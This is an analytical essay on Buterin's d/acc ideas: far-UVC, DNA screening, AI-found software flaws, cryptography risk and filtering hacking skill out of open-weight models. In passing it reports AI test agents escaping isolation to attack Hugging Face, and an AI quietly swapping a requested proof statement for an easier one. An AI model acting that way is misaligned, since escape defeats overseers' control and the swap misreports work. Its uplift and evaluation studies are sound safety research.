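The difference between the bright and medium settings reflects a disagreement about safety. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection recommends no more than 23 millijoules of far-UVC light per square centimeter over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists allows 478 millijoules for skin, about twenty times as much. The medium setting roughly follows the stricter limit, and the bright one stays within the looser limit. A decision by either body could therefore help far-UVC more than a lot of engineering work would.

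Laboratory comparisons by the same team suggest that viruses would be easier to disable than the bacterium in the chamber. In *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020) had found that doses of 1.2 to 1.7 millijoules per square centimeter disabled 99.9% of two coronaviruses that infect people.

These two sets of results don't quite agree. At the medium setting, the average dose at head height was about half a millijoule per square centimeter each hour. Killing 99.9% of the germs in a well-mixed room is equivalent to about seven air changes, so that dose should equal only two or three air changes an hour against a coronavirus, but the rate measured in the chamber was 35 against a tougher microbe. Air near the ceiling gets much more light than air at head height, which may explain a lot of the gap. Still, a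 school that buys lamps should probably expect less than the chamber result, especially since Eadie and colleagues warn that real rooms may be larger and mix their air less well.

In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (2024), Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues report that four far-UVC ceiling lamps markedly reduced the amount of live mouse norovirus in the air of a room where staff cleaned mouse cages. Their earlier tests were in sealed chambers, so this result answers the objection that the lamps work only in empty chambers, but the study measured airborne virus rather than illness.

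### Whether fewer people fall ill

Older ultraviolet lamps have prevented infections in some settings. Eadie and colleagues describe a 1942 study in which measles and mumps spread less in classrooms with ultraviolet light near the ceiling, and a later experiment in which guinea pigs breathed air from tuberculosis patients. In the later experiment, 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis without the light and 9.5% with it. That experiment was a favorable test for the lamps because it studied infection through the patients' air. People also catch diseases at home, on the bus, by touch, and from whoever is talking to them.

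The best recent evidence from ordinary life is a randomized trial in four Australian homes for the elderly, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted 179 commercial devices in corridors, lobbies, dining rooms and other shared spaces. These devices clean air as it passes through ultraviolet light, so the trial did not test far-UVC shining on a whole room. Each home had two matched zones. The devices in one zone ran for six weeks while those in the other stayed off, and the zones swapped after a two-week break. The trial went through seven of these cycles between August 2021 and November 2023.

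Residents had 248 respiratory infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. After adjustment, the infection rate was 9% lower with the devices on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

Shoubridge and colleagues also report a more encouraging result, from an analysis they added because the trial ran much longer than planned. The running total of infections grew by 2.29 a week with the devices on and 2.61 with them off, a statistically significant difference of 12.2%. This deserves less weight than the main result. A running total includes each bad outbreak in every later week, which makes a trend look steadier than the underlying infections were. The researchers corrected for some of this, but the analysis still relied on the same few hundred illnesses.

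Cleaning the air may still help, because the researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of infections and it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also put no devices in bedrooms, and residents and staff moved freely between zones. The trial is good evidence that a lamp that cuts bacteria by 90% won't necessarily cut illness in a building by 90%.

Timing may be part of the reason. With three air changes per hour, a microbe stays in a well-mixed room for an average of twenty minutes. The medium far-UVC setting cuts its average time alive to about a minute and a half. This greatly helps someone across the room but does little for someone leaning over a resident to help her eat, because breath crosses that distance in a few seconds.

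Researchers have also begun to test whether far-UVC prevents illness. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* covers six months in care homes, during which 690 infections led to hospital treatment over 94,235 resident-days. Homes with far-UVC had fewer of these infections. But the study did not assign homes at random, and those with lamps only in common rooms did better than those that also had them in bedrooms. Adding lamps should not reduce the benefit, so some other difference between the homes may explain at least part of the improvement.

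A French trial should provide clearer evidence about ultraviolet devices in general. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a plan to use 848 devices in twelve nursing homes. All the devices are switched on, but some have a hidden filter that blocks the light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. Each home spends one winter with working devices and one with filtered devices, and the second winter ended in April 2026.

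A modest effect could still matter in an epidemic. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks when transmission falls by more than 1 − 1/R. That threshold is 23% for an R of 1.3 and 67% for an R of 3. A 9% reduction would be too small by itself in either case, but it comes from treating only some rooms in a few buildings, and clean air would be used alongside vaccines and masks. Nobody has yet shown what would happen if a whole city cleaned its indoor air.

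### Why the market provides too little

A café owner who installs air cleaners pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. A customer who avoids influenza because of them never finds out, and the people he would have infected may never have visited the café. Customers can't see whether the air is clean, so they won't pay extra for it. The largest benefit, a smaller pandemic, depends on air cleaners in many other buildings and may not arrive for decades.

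Research has the same problem, because a company that pays for a good trial of far-UVC helps every rival that sells a 222-nanometer lamp, and a disappointing result would hurt its own sales. Employers have some reason to buy clean air, since they lose money when workers are ill, so the market won't fail completely. But this is a fairly clear example of Buterin's claim that profit alone won't lead people to the technologies they most need.

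Vitalik Buterin puts his own money into this area through Balvi, a charitable fund he set up to fight COVID-19 and future pandemics. Philanthropy suits this research because one donor can pay for a trial or an open design that everyone can then use. It is much less suited to installing clean-air equipment in every school and nursing home in a country. That would take public money or a building code, so even the easiest case for d/acc seems to need some help from the state. A building code is an order from a central authority, though few people would regard one as tyranny.

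### How much AI helps an attacker

Clean indoor air matters more if biological attacks are becoming easier, and many people worry that AI will make them easier. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But one researcher points out, in an account published by METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that this did not show whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

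He and the research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The novices had eight weeks to carry out tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

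Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats this as some assurance that AI did not have a large effect, while noting signs of modest help on individual tasks. That is reasonable, but the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out that AI doubled or halved a novice's chances. The better-supported conclusion is that the work was very hard for beginners with or without AI.

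The result is also likely to become outdated quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the RAND think tank later reviewed the novices' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. Newer models tend to give better advice, though hands-on skill may still be slow to teach through a screen. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might know which advice to ignore.

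### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker still needs physical material, whatever information an AI system provides. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on these orders. The company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

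The idea of screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA dates from 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how private groups then wrote screening software that companies could use voluntarily. In 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

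The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 under the name NSTM-6 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, goes through its terms:

- Anyone who takes federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
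- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, maintains the list of worrying sequences, and tests the screening systems by trying to get past them.
- A benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
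- Violators can lose their funding immediately and go without federal money for up to five years.

The policy has large gaps. It doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*, reports the reactions of several American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that somebody could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that machines already in laboratories are exempt. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. The rules also don't apply outside the United States, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

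Screening could miss dangerous orders even if its supporters met their goals. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the funder Sentinel Bio hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen and 90% of providers will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures applied to a randomly chosen company, a dangerous order would still get through about 28% of the time. They therefore want to keep attackers from finding out which companies are lax. This secrecy is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Buterin's preference for open systems that anyone can check.

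### Whether screening is narrow enough

Screening is a restriction, so d/acc can't count it simply as a way to speed up defense. But it stops only a small class of orders and lets the rest of biology continue. Monrad and colleagues make cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of their conditions for success. Screening also places no limit on AI models, unlike proposals to filter dangerous biology out of their training data, and most of its cost falls outside the AI industry. This may be one reason the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. But American DNA manufacturers signed it too. Firms that screen voluntarily compete with firms that save money by not screening, and a rule for everyone would end that disadvantage.

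An accelerationist could point out that the limit has been growing for twenty years. Screening began as a voluntary practice and then became a condition of funding. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarizes a bill that would extend it to gene synthesis providers in general. Most of that growth has been in who must screen, which closes loopholes without forbidding any new research. But the list of suspect sequences has grown too. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* defines them as all sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated organisms. As AI makes it easier to design sequences that match no known pathogen, screeners will have to rely less on a list and more on judging what a sequence might do.

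In July 2026 the American government introduced another, much broader biological restriction when it prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that could make a germ more harmful or more resistant to treatment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy replaced a mainly list-based system with a general assessment of risk. Federally funded institutions now have to evaluate all their life-science research against it, including work nobody had considered dangerous. Some of that work may be defensive, since a scientist who wants a vaccine to keep working has reason to study how a virus might escape it. The policy is much closer to what accelerationists fear than a check on mail-order DNA is.

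Screening raises a different concern for Buterin about control. NIST decides which sequences are suspicious, flagged orders go to the FBI, and a machine in a scientist's own laboratory can't run without permission. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. The kind of cryptography Buterin favors might help by letting a machine prove that an order passed the check without revealing the sequence, but someone would still have to decide which sequences are suspicious.

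Supporters of d/acc can probably accept that much authority over one product, given how much damage a single dangerous order could do if screening missed it. They have less reason to treat screening as a substitute for defense. Gronvall says there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help whether the next pandemic came from a laboratory or from nature.

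## Software security when AI finds the flaws

A programmer can use a flaw-finding tool to repair software, and a criminal can use the same tool to break into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions such tools as an example of defensive AI that may also help malicious users. In Jervis's table they belong in the top row, where offense and defense look the same. There is no separate defensive version for supporters of d/acc to speed up, so they need some reason to think that defenders will gain more than attackers when both have the tool.

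In September 2026, Vitalik Buterin rejected the idea that AI hacking dooms cybersecurity and called the field "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together", according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*.

### A forecast and a bet

Buterin was arguing with Liron Shapira, an investor who hosts a debate show about the dangers of AI. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin minimiza riesgos a enfrentar por Bitcoin* (2026) reports that on 6 September Shapira gave a 50% chance that bitcoin's price would fall by more than half within two years because AI would undermine confidence in its security. Buterin answered that about 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, so he is already betting against that outcome.

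The bet shows that Buterin means what he says, but it also gives him a reason to reassure people. Bitcoin's price is also a poor test, because it has fallen by more than half before for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could hold steady while hackers stole from bank accounts and hospital databases.

The two men also disagree less than the forecast suggests. Buterin is optimistic about the long run, and wallstreet:online's *Droht Bitcoin wegen KI ein 50-%-Crash?* reports that he sees the greater danger in the transition, while attackers and defenders are both getting stronger AI. Shapira (2026) accepts that cybersecurity "works to some degree" as long as nobody has built superintelligence. His doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligence is a separate issue. They disagree about how long the transition will last and how much people will lose during it.

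### Proving that a program is secure

Pessimists about software security usually argue that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Buterin hopes to overcome this disadvantage through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. His May 2026 essay, *A shallow dive into formal verification*, explains the method.

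Buterin (2026) begins with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Every third number is even. Checking the first million numbers would not prove that this pattern continues, but a short argument does. The sequence starts odd, odd, even, so the next three numbers must be odd + even = odd, even + odd = odd, and odd + odd = even. The same reasoning applies to each later group of three, so the pattern repeats forever.

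A program is a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it. Someone writes down what the program must do, and someone else writes a proof that it does so for every possible input. A small piece of software then checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This is useful when the writer is an AI.

Proofs of this kind have existed for decades, but they take so much expert labor that few programmers use them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called formal verification "a bit of a fringe pursuit" and expected AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering. Buterin now lets AI models write proofs for hours without supervision and reads only the final statement. In September he argued that if AI can prove Fermat's Last Theorem and solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, it can also prove that a very complicated program is secure.

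That doesn't quite follow, because mathematicians had already stated Fermat's theorem precisely, and it was true. Somebody still has to write a precise statement that a program is secure. For most existing programs that statement is probably false, and a false statement can't be proved. Trying to prove it may show where the program fails, but people then have to rewrite the program and persuade everyone to install the new version.

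The method has also had trouble with large programs. One common approach uses software that turns a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove. The developers of Lean, the language of Buterin's examples, acknowledged in a June presentation (Lean, 2026) that this approach has not scaled so far. Buterin forecasts that AI will change that, which is plausible given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics.

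Buterin expects the largest gains where describing the goal is much easier than writing the code. Encrypted messaging is a good example because its main requirement is that only people with the right key can read a message. A user interface is a poor example, and according to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, he concedes that a full description of a secure interface might be as long as its code.

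Buterin therefore wants to divide software into a small secure core and everything else. The core would include part of the operating system, and programmers would verify it completely. Other programs could be hastily written and full of bugs, but they would run in sandboxes that give each program only the permissions it needs. The core would also no longer have to compromise between speed and readability, because an AI could write a very fast version that no human can follow and a slow version that people can read, then prove that the two always give the same result.

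### What a proof can miss

Buterin openly acknowledges that verified software has failed. In 2011, researchers found bugs in a verified compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Its designers had assumed that another tool would catch numbers too large for one kind of instruction. In November 2025, a verified cryptographic library turned out to produce different keys from the same input on different computers, because the proof didn't cover one part of the code. In a related library, a badly formed message could crash the program.

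In all these cases, the developers had either verified only part of the system or forgotten to require something important. Attackers can also bypass the mathematics. Someone a few meters from a device may be able to work out its secret key by measuring its electrical signals, even though the encryption has no mathematical flaws.

Buterin says that an AI model he was using once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of the easier statement, so a person has to notice the substitution.

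*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a fair case that this is still progress. A reader no longer has to follow every line of a generated proof and can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. But "secure" can mean that nobody can forge a message, that stealing a key today doesn't reveal earlier messages, or that one broken server doesn't expose the others. Buterin says a definition of security can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important.

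He even says that nobody can prove software "correct" in the ordinary sense, because that would mean comparing it with what people want, which nobody can write down in full. He proposes that people describe what they want in several different ways and check the descriptions against each other. He suggests asking ten friends what a program should do and trying to prove every item on their lists. If an item can't be proved, either the program or the friend is wrong. This will catch many omissions, but not those that all ten friends share.

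### Why defenders may lose before they win

Even if Buterin is right about the long run, better tools could help attackers in the meantime. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides of a conflict double their effort. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

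Their model of software concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, and that attacker and defender each find a share p of them, independently of each other. The attacker finds 100·p flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − p of those, so the number open to attack is

100 · p · (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker will have found, on average, 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, and falls back to 9 if each finds 90%. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defender has missed so few.

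This assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also closes it. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and millions of people may have to install it. If defenders patch only 80% of what they find before an attack, the formula becomes 100 · p · (1 − 0.8p):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open if defenders patch everything they find | Open if they patch 80% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 9 |
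| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | about 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Slow patching does little harm when tools are poor, but the harm becomes large as they improve. It also delays the point at which better tools start to help defenders. If defenders patch every flaw they find, that point comes when each side finds half the flaws, but if they patch only 80%, it comes at about 63%. If they patch half or less, better tools keep helping the attacker until each side finds every flaw.

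Counting open flaws also makes the defender's position look better than it is, because one flaw may be enough to get in. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender promptly patches every flaw it finds, the formula leaves one open flaw on average and about a 63% chance that at least one is open. This is a good reason to take verification seriously, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws rather than only reducing their number, as a search does.

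Some of the model's other assumptions understate the defender's chances. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. For that reason, they considered the short-run effect of automation unclear. Other assumptions overstate the defender's chances, because the model has a single round and a fixed number of flaws. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and Buterin expects AI to produce a lot of hasty code.

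Buterin quotes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, as saying that the number of defects is limited and that defenders can finally expect to find them all. Mozilla has engineers to act on what its tools find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with organizations that are slower to adopt new defenses, and notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defense, because an attacker who improves will beat a defender who does nothing.

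### The attacks of 2026

Attackers seem to have gained ground during the first half of the year, at least in cryptocurrency. Blockaid, a blockchain security firm, counted 240% more incidents in those six months than in all of 2025, according to iProUP. The firm has an interest in alarming figures, and its count doesn't show how many incidents involved AI.

Government tests give some idea of what the models can do. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published results from ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking skill. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026) reports that the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 32.2%. That gap gives defenders some time, if they have access to the stronger models and attackers don't. (Who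 should have access is a dispute of its own.)

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them. No criminal was directing them, so the attack is mainly an example of AI as an adversary. But it also matters for Buterin's design, which depends on sandboxes that programs can't escape, so sandboxes would have to be among the first things anyone verifies.

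The clearest test of the model came in October. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language maintained by a small group. In August, a researcher at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server. OpenAI had paid for the audit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Calif and others told the maintainers, who prepared a fix in secret.

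The secret didn't last:

- **17 October.** Someone tried to use the flaws against a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract hackers. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them.
- **20 October.** A user of the Hacker News forum revealed that the flaws existed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* recounts. A working attack tool was soon circulating.
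- **21 October.** The maintainers released the fix. The internet company Cloudflare had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw hundreds of thousands within two hours afterwards, and millions by that night.

These figures come from *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* by Richter (2026), whose own site runs on PHP. Finnish and Dutch authorities took public websites offline, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its economic database. Several unrelated incidents came to light at the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, called the day probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far.

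The defenders found the flaws first, with a head start of about two months and arguably two years, but they couldn't fix them quickly everywhere. ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* cites a BBC account that PHP's developers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone would exploit it. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that they didn't treat it as urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions.

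Many sites could not install the official fix because it covered only PHP 8.2 and later. By Protos' count, this left out over a third of PHP sites. (Tom's Hardware says 73% of installations run unsupported versions, but it describes them all as PHP 7 sites, which Protos puts at 27%.) The maintainers added makeshift patches for some older versions. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says that versions older than PHP 7.4 get no patch, so a flaw that attackers now know about will stay open on those sites for as long as they run.

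The damage is harder to estimate. The security firm Check Point reported that the flaws had affected 10% of organizations worldwide, but that figure may include failed attacks. A friendly researcher found the flaws before a criminal did, which an accelerationist could cite as evidence that the system worked, though it was partly luck. But a founder of Wiz, the security firm that confirmed the flaws, doubts that humans would ever have found them. If he is right, the old mistake would have stayed harmless without AI, which created the emergency as well as providing the warning.

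The episode is also awkward for d/acc because Buterin fears a future in which internet security comes only from economies of scale. In October, the best quick defense for a small website was to be a customer of a very large company. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for its customers' websites, had worked out some protection before the public announcement and could apply it to many sites at once.

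PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Secure free software suffers from the same market failure as clean indoor air, since everyone benefits from it and hardly anyone pays for it. Philanthropy can help, and iProUP reports that Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biological defense and cybersecurity. But the effect depends on what donors fund. Paying for audits moves a project down the table above, possibly toward the worst row if there is no money for repairs. D/acc funders would do better to pay first for work that attackers can't use, such as writing patches, getting people to install them, and replacing old code with verified code.

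That work takes time, and Buterin increasingly says so. In October he wrote that the world needs as much time as possible to harden its systems, review old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive. At an Ethereum conference in Mumbai on 3 November, he said that AI was invalidating basic security assumptions, including that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws (Faridi, 2026, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*). This doesn't contradict what he said in September, but it is much closer to Shapira's view.

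### When AI attacks the cryptography

A proof that encrypted messages are secure usually assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. AI that is good at mathematics might solve that problem, and outsiders could then read the messages even though the proof was still valid.

Buterin raised this danger on 8 October. His example was RSA, an old and widely used method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A 64-byte key would be enough if the obvious way of finding factors were the fastest, but mathematicians found much faster ways, so a safe key now needs nearly 400 bytes. He suspects that similar shortcuts may exist for newer methods, and that AI could find in two years what would have taken mathematicians fifty. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* quotes him as seeing a "good chance" of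 serious damage to lattice-based cryptography, which many engineers chose because they expect it to resist quantum computers.

AI's skill at mathematics had made Buterin optimistic in September. But the same skill can produce proofs for defenders and shortcuts for attackers, and nobody knows which will come faster. For digital signatures, Ethereum's fallback is to build them from hash functions, which scramble data and have very little mathematical structure to exploit. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets, has no such fallback, because mathematicians have shown that hash functions alone are not enough to build it. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that he also warned people not to rush their money into new wallets.

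Within two months, in early December, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Cloudflare's chief executive said there were worse things than breaking RSA encryption with standard 2048-bit keys. Mowshowitz told his readers to upgrade, but put off a full account until the situation was clearer.

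Some of the main post-quantum methods are the lattice-based ones that Buterin warned about, so an engineer who moves everything to them could have to move it all again.

Mathematics of this kind would have to stay secret for much longer than an ordinary bug. PHP's maintainers needed to keep quiet for about two months and didn't quite manage it. Replacing cryptography takes years (the Ethereum Foundation's target is 2029), and it seems unlikely that anyone could keep a powerful mathematical idea secret for that long, especially if other laboratories' models can rediscover it. Publishing the idea would give attackers a method against everyone who hadn't yet switched to new cryptography. It would also expose old messages that somebody had recorded, which no patch can protect.

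But if the findings stay secret, outsiders have to trust a government or company that says they must replace their security methods and that the new ones are better. Buterin wants people to rely on code they can check instead of trusting a few powerful organizations, and they couldn't check secret findings. Engineers also couldn't tell which other methods the same idea might break.

A partial solution exists for at least some kinds of break. Someone who claims they can break RSA could factor a large number chosen by other people and publish the factors. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying, and the method would stay secret.

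## Open AI models and vetted access

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with about three trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters, known as open weights, by 4 November, which would let anyone run and alter the model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about hacking from the training data because it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

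Two parts of d/acc conflict over open models. Decentralization is a reason to support them, because nobody can cut off a user who has a copy, but caution means keeping an expert hacker's skills from the public. Buterin approved of Moonshot's approach, which seemed to satisfy both, since everyone would get the same model with the same capabilities missing.

### Limiting uses and limiting users

A developer can limit what a model does or who may use it, and iProUP reports that Buterin considers limiting uses much less serious than limiting users. If Moonshot leaves out the training that makes a model good at writing attacks, neither a bank in New York nor a hospital in Buenos Aires gets that capability. If a company includes the capability but sells access only to approved customers, the bank will probably qualify and the hospital may not.

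Limiting who can use a model also requires people to check applicants' identities, decide which of them to trust, and watch for approved users who misbehave or share their accounts. Buterin fears that if the world handles this first wave of AI dangers badly, heavily restricted models, bank-style identity checks for every kind of use, and intrusive surveillance will become normal. Access to AI would then depend on people's credentials and nationality, making some of them second-, third- or fourth-class citizens.

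Buterin returned to this idea in his essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), which describes people who expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the nineteenth century, countries outside Europe had to face industrialized opponents without industry of their own. Buterin finds it natural that people who expect a repeat want all of humanity to share AI, and that they object when a small group in one country decides who gets what level of access.

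Defenders and attackers, however, need the same hacking tools, so a developer that wants to treat them differently has to find out who its users are. If it refuses to ask, it has to deny hacking skills to both groups.

### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot found hacking material in two late stages of training and removed it while keeping general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, in which developers train a model on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text than the one it starts with. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

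Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the filtering, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Filtering doubled the gap to a perfect score, but K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking and beat Kimi K3, its predecessor from July. Nobody outside the company has verified the comparison.

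Outsiders have tested the finished model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports these scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Index (overall security skill) | 41% | 64% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |

K3.1 Pro's improvement at command-line work probably explains much of the rest. The model became far better at long jobs in which it runs a program, reads the error and tries again, which hackers do a great deal. Moonshot could remove training on hacking, but it couldn't remove the general skill hacking relies on without making the model worse at programming. It may still have kept its promise, which was only to avoid extending the frontier, because an open model can be much more dangerous than the last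 open model while staying behind the best closed ones.

Kimi K3's score of 32.2% on ExploitBench in July is not evidence that omission works either. iProUP lists reduced hacking skills among K3's features, but the removal Moonshot announced in October applied to K3.1 Pro.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the two governments' account, explains what the score measures. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build a working attack in stages. In the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. But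 it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary criminal would have to get past those safeguards before one of the models would help with an attack. The gap between K3 and the best hacking help such a person could get was therefore probably smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%.

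The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation for K3's weakness. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the answers of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. A model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples of them for another model to learn from. If this explains K3's weakness, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones, but the July tests can't show whether it does.

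### Whether a model can stay ignorant

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot has already published K3's weights. Moonshot can't recall them, and no developer can stop people from training an open model further. The value of leaving material out of an open model therefore depends on how hard it is to put back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text, while a milder one used a small classifier to let harmless documents back into the final stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects,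 but no better than chance on the dangerous topics in the harder of two test formats.

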